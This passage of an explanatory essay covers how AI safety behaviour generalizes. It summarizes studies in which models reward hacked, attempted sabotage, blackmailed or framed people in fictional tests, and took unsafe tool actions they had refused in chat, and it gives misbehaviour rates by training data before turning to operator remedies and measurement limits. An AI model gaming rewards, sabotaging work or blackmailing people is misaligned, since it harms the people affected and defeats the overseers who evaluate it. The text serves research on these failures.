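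*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a model that learned to reward hack in programming exercises, which means it earned the reward in training without doing the task as intended, for example by making a broken program pass its tests. The model also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. After the usual safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

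The gap between chat and action also appears in models without a history of reward hacking. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts, some of which asked for a text answer while others gave the model tools. Models took the unsafe action for up to 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker during tool use, but restoring it prevented fewer than half of the unsafe actions. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found a similar gap when language models controlled robots, but it used small samples and only one wording for each task.

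Part of the difficulty may be that safe behavior is harder to generalize than behavior that ignores safety. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated one who ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally well, but the models with the safe teacher had much more trouble with new tasks. The proposed reason is that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. A kitchen robot should carry a knife with the blade down and a full cup with the rim up, and learning one of these rules doesn't teach it the other. If this explanation is right, more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough to make a model safe on new ones.

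Anthropic had some success with a different kind of data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Nearly all the safety training for the company's Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers think this gap was the main cause of the bad behaviour. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved:

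| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising, since these chats were much less like the test than the other data. It suggests that the main problem with ordinary safety chats was how little practice they gave the model in reasoning about conflicts between a goal and a rule, rather than the chat format. The advice chats gave it a lot of that practice. The quality of the answers mattered too. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. Adding descriptions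 of tools to ordinary safety training also helped, even though the model had no use for the tools.

Training on examples close to the test also generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. As with the Go programs, removing a known failure was easier than removing similar ones. After reporting substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated workplaces in a later study and found new kinds of worrying behaviour.

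### How operators deal with the remaining gap

Operators can collect the situations a system meets in use and add them to its training data, as DAgger does with an expert's corrections. KataGo's developer does this with positions that players find online. The measured benefit is clear for those positions but weak for new variants. Physical Intelligence uses a similar method, in which a person talks a robot through an unfamiliar task. Ai and colleagues describe training the model on the recorded instructions so that it learns to give itself the same directions and the robot can later do the task alone.

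It is unclear how quickly a robot could improve if it kept learning this way for months. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws for robots mostly describe training before use, the variety of the training data, or extra computation during a single attempt. None directly describes a robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skills. For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while an attacker is still looking for weaknesses, but they did not test this.

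The system can also ask a person for help. This works well if the requests come at different times. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars asks a question every two hours, and that a member of staff needs a minute to answer. On average, about eight people are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 200. Distribution shift often affects many cars at once, so a company that staffs for ordinary days will have too few people when that happens.

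There is little good evidence on how well such measures work in public use. The two collisions in Phoenix are on record, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of badly towed vehicles that Waymo's cars passed safely. Similarly, the 7,000 successful crossings don't give a success rate without the number of lights where cars got stuck. Companies largely choose which successes to publish, and regulators mostly hear about accidents. A software update may also change the training data, the model and the rules for asking for help at once, so a lower accident rate afterwards doesn't show which change caused it.

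It is harder to tell whether a fix has worked when the situation is rare. Waymo changed its software after the accidents, but the absence of further collisions of this kind could mean either that the change worked or that such trucks are uncommon. To be 95 per cent confident that its cars now mishandle fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with these trucks, Waymo would need to observe about 3,000 encounters without a mistake.
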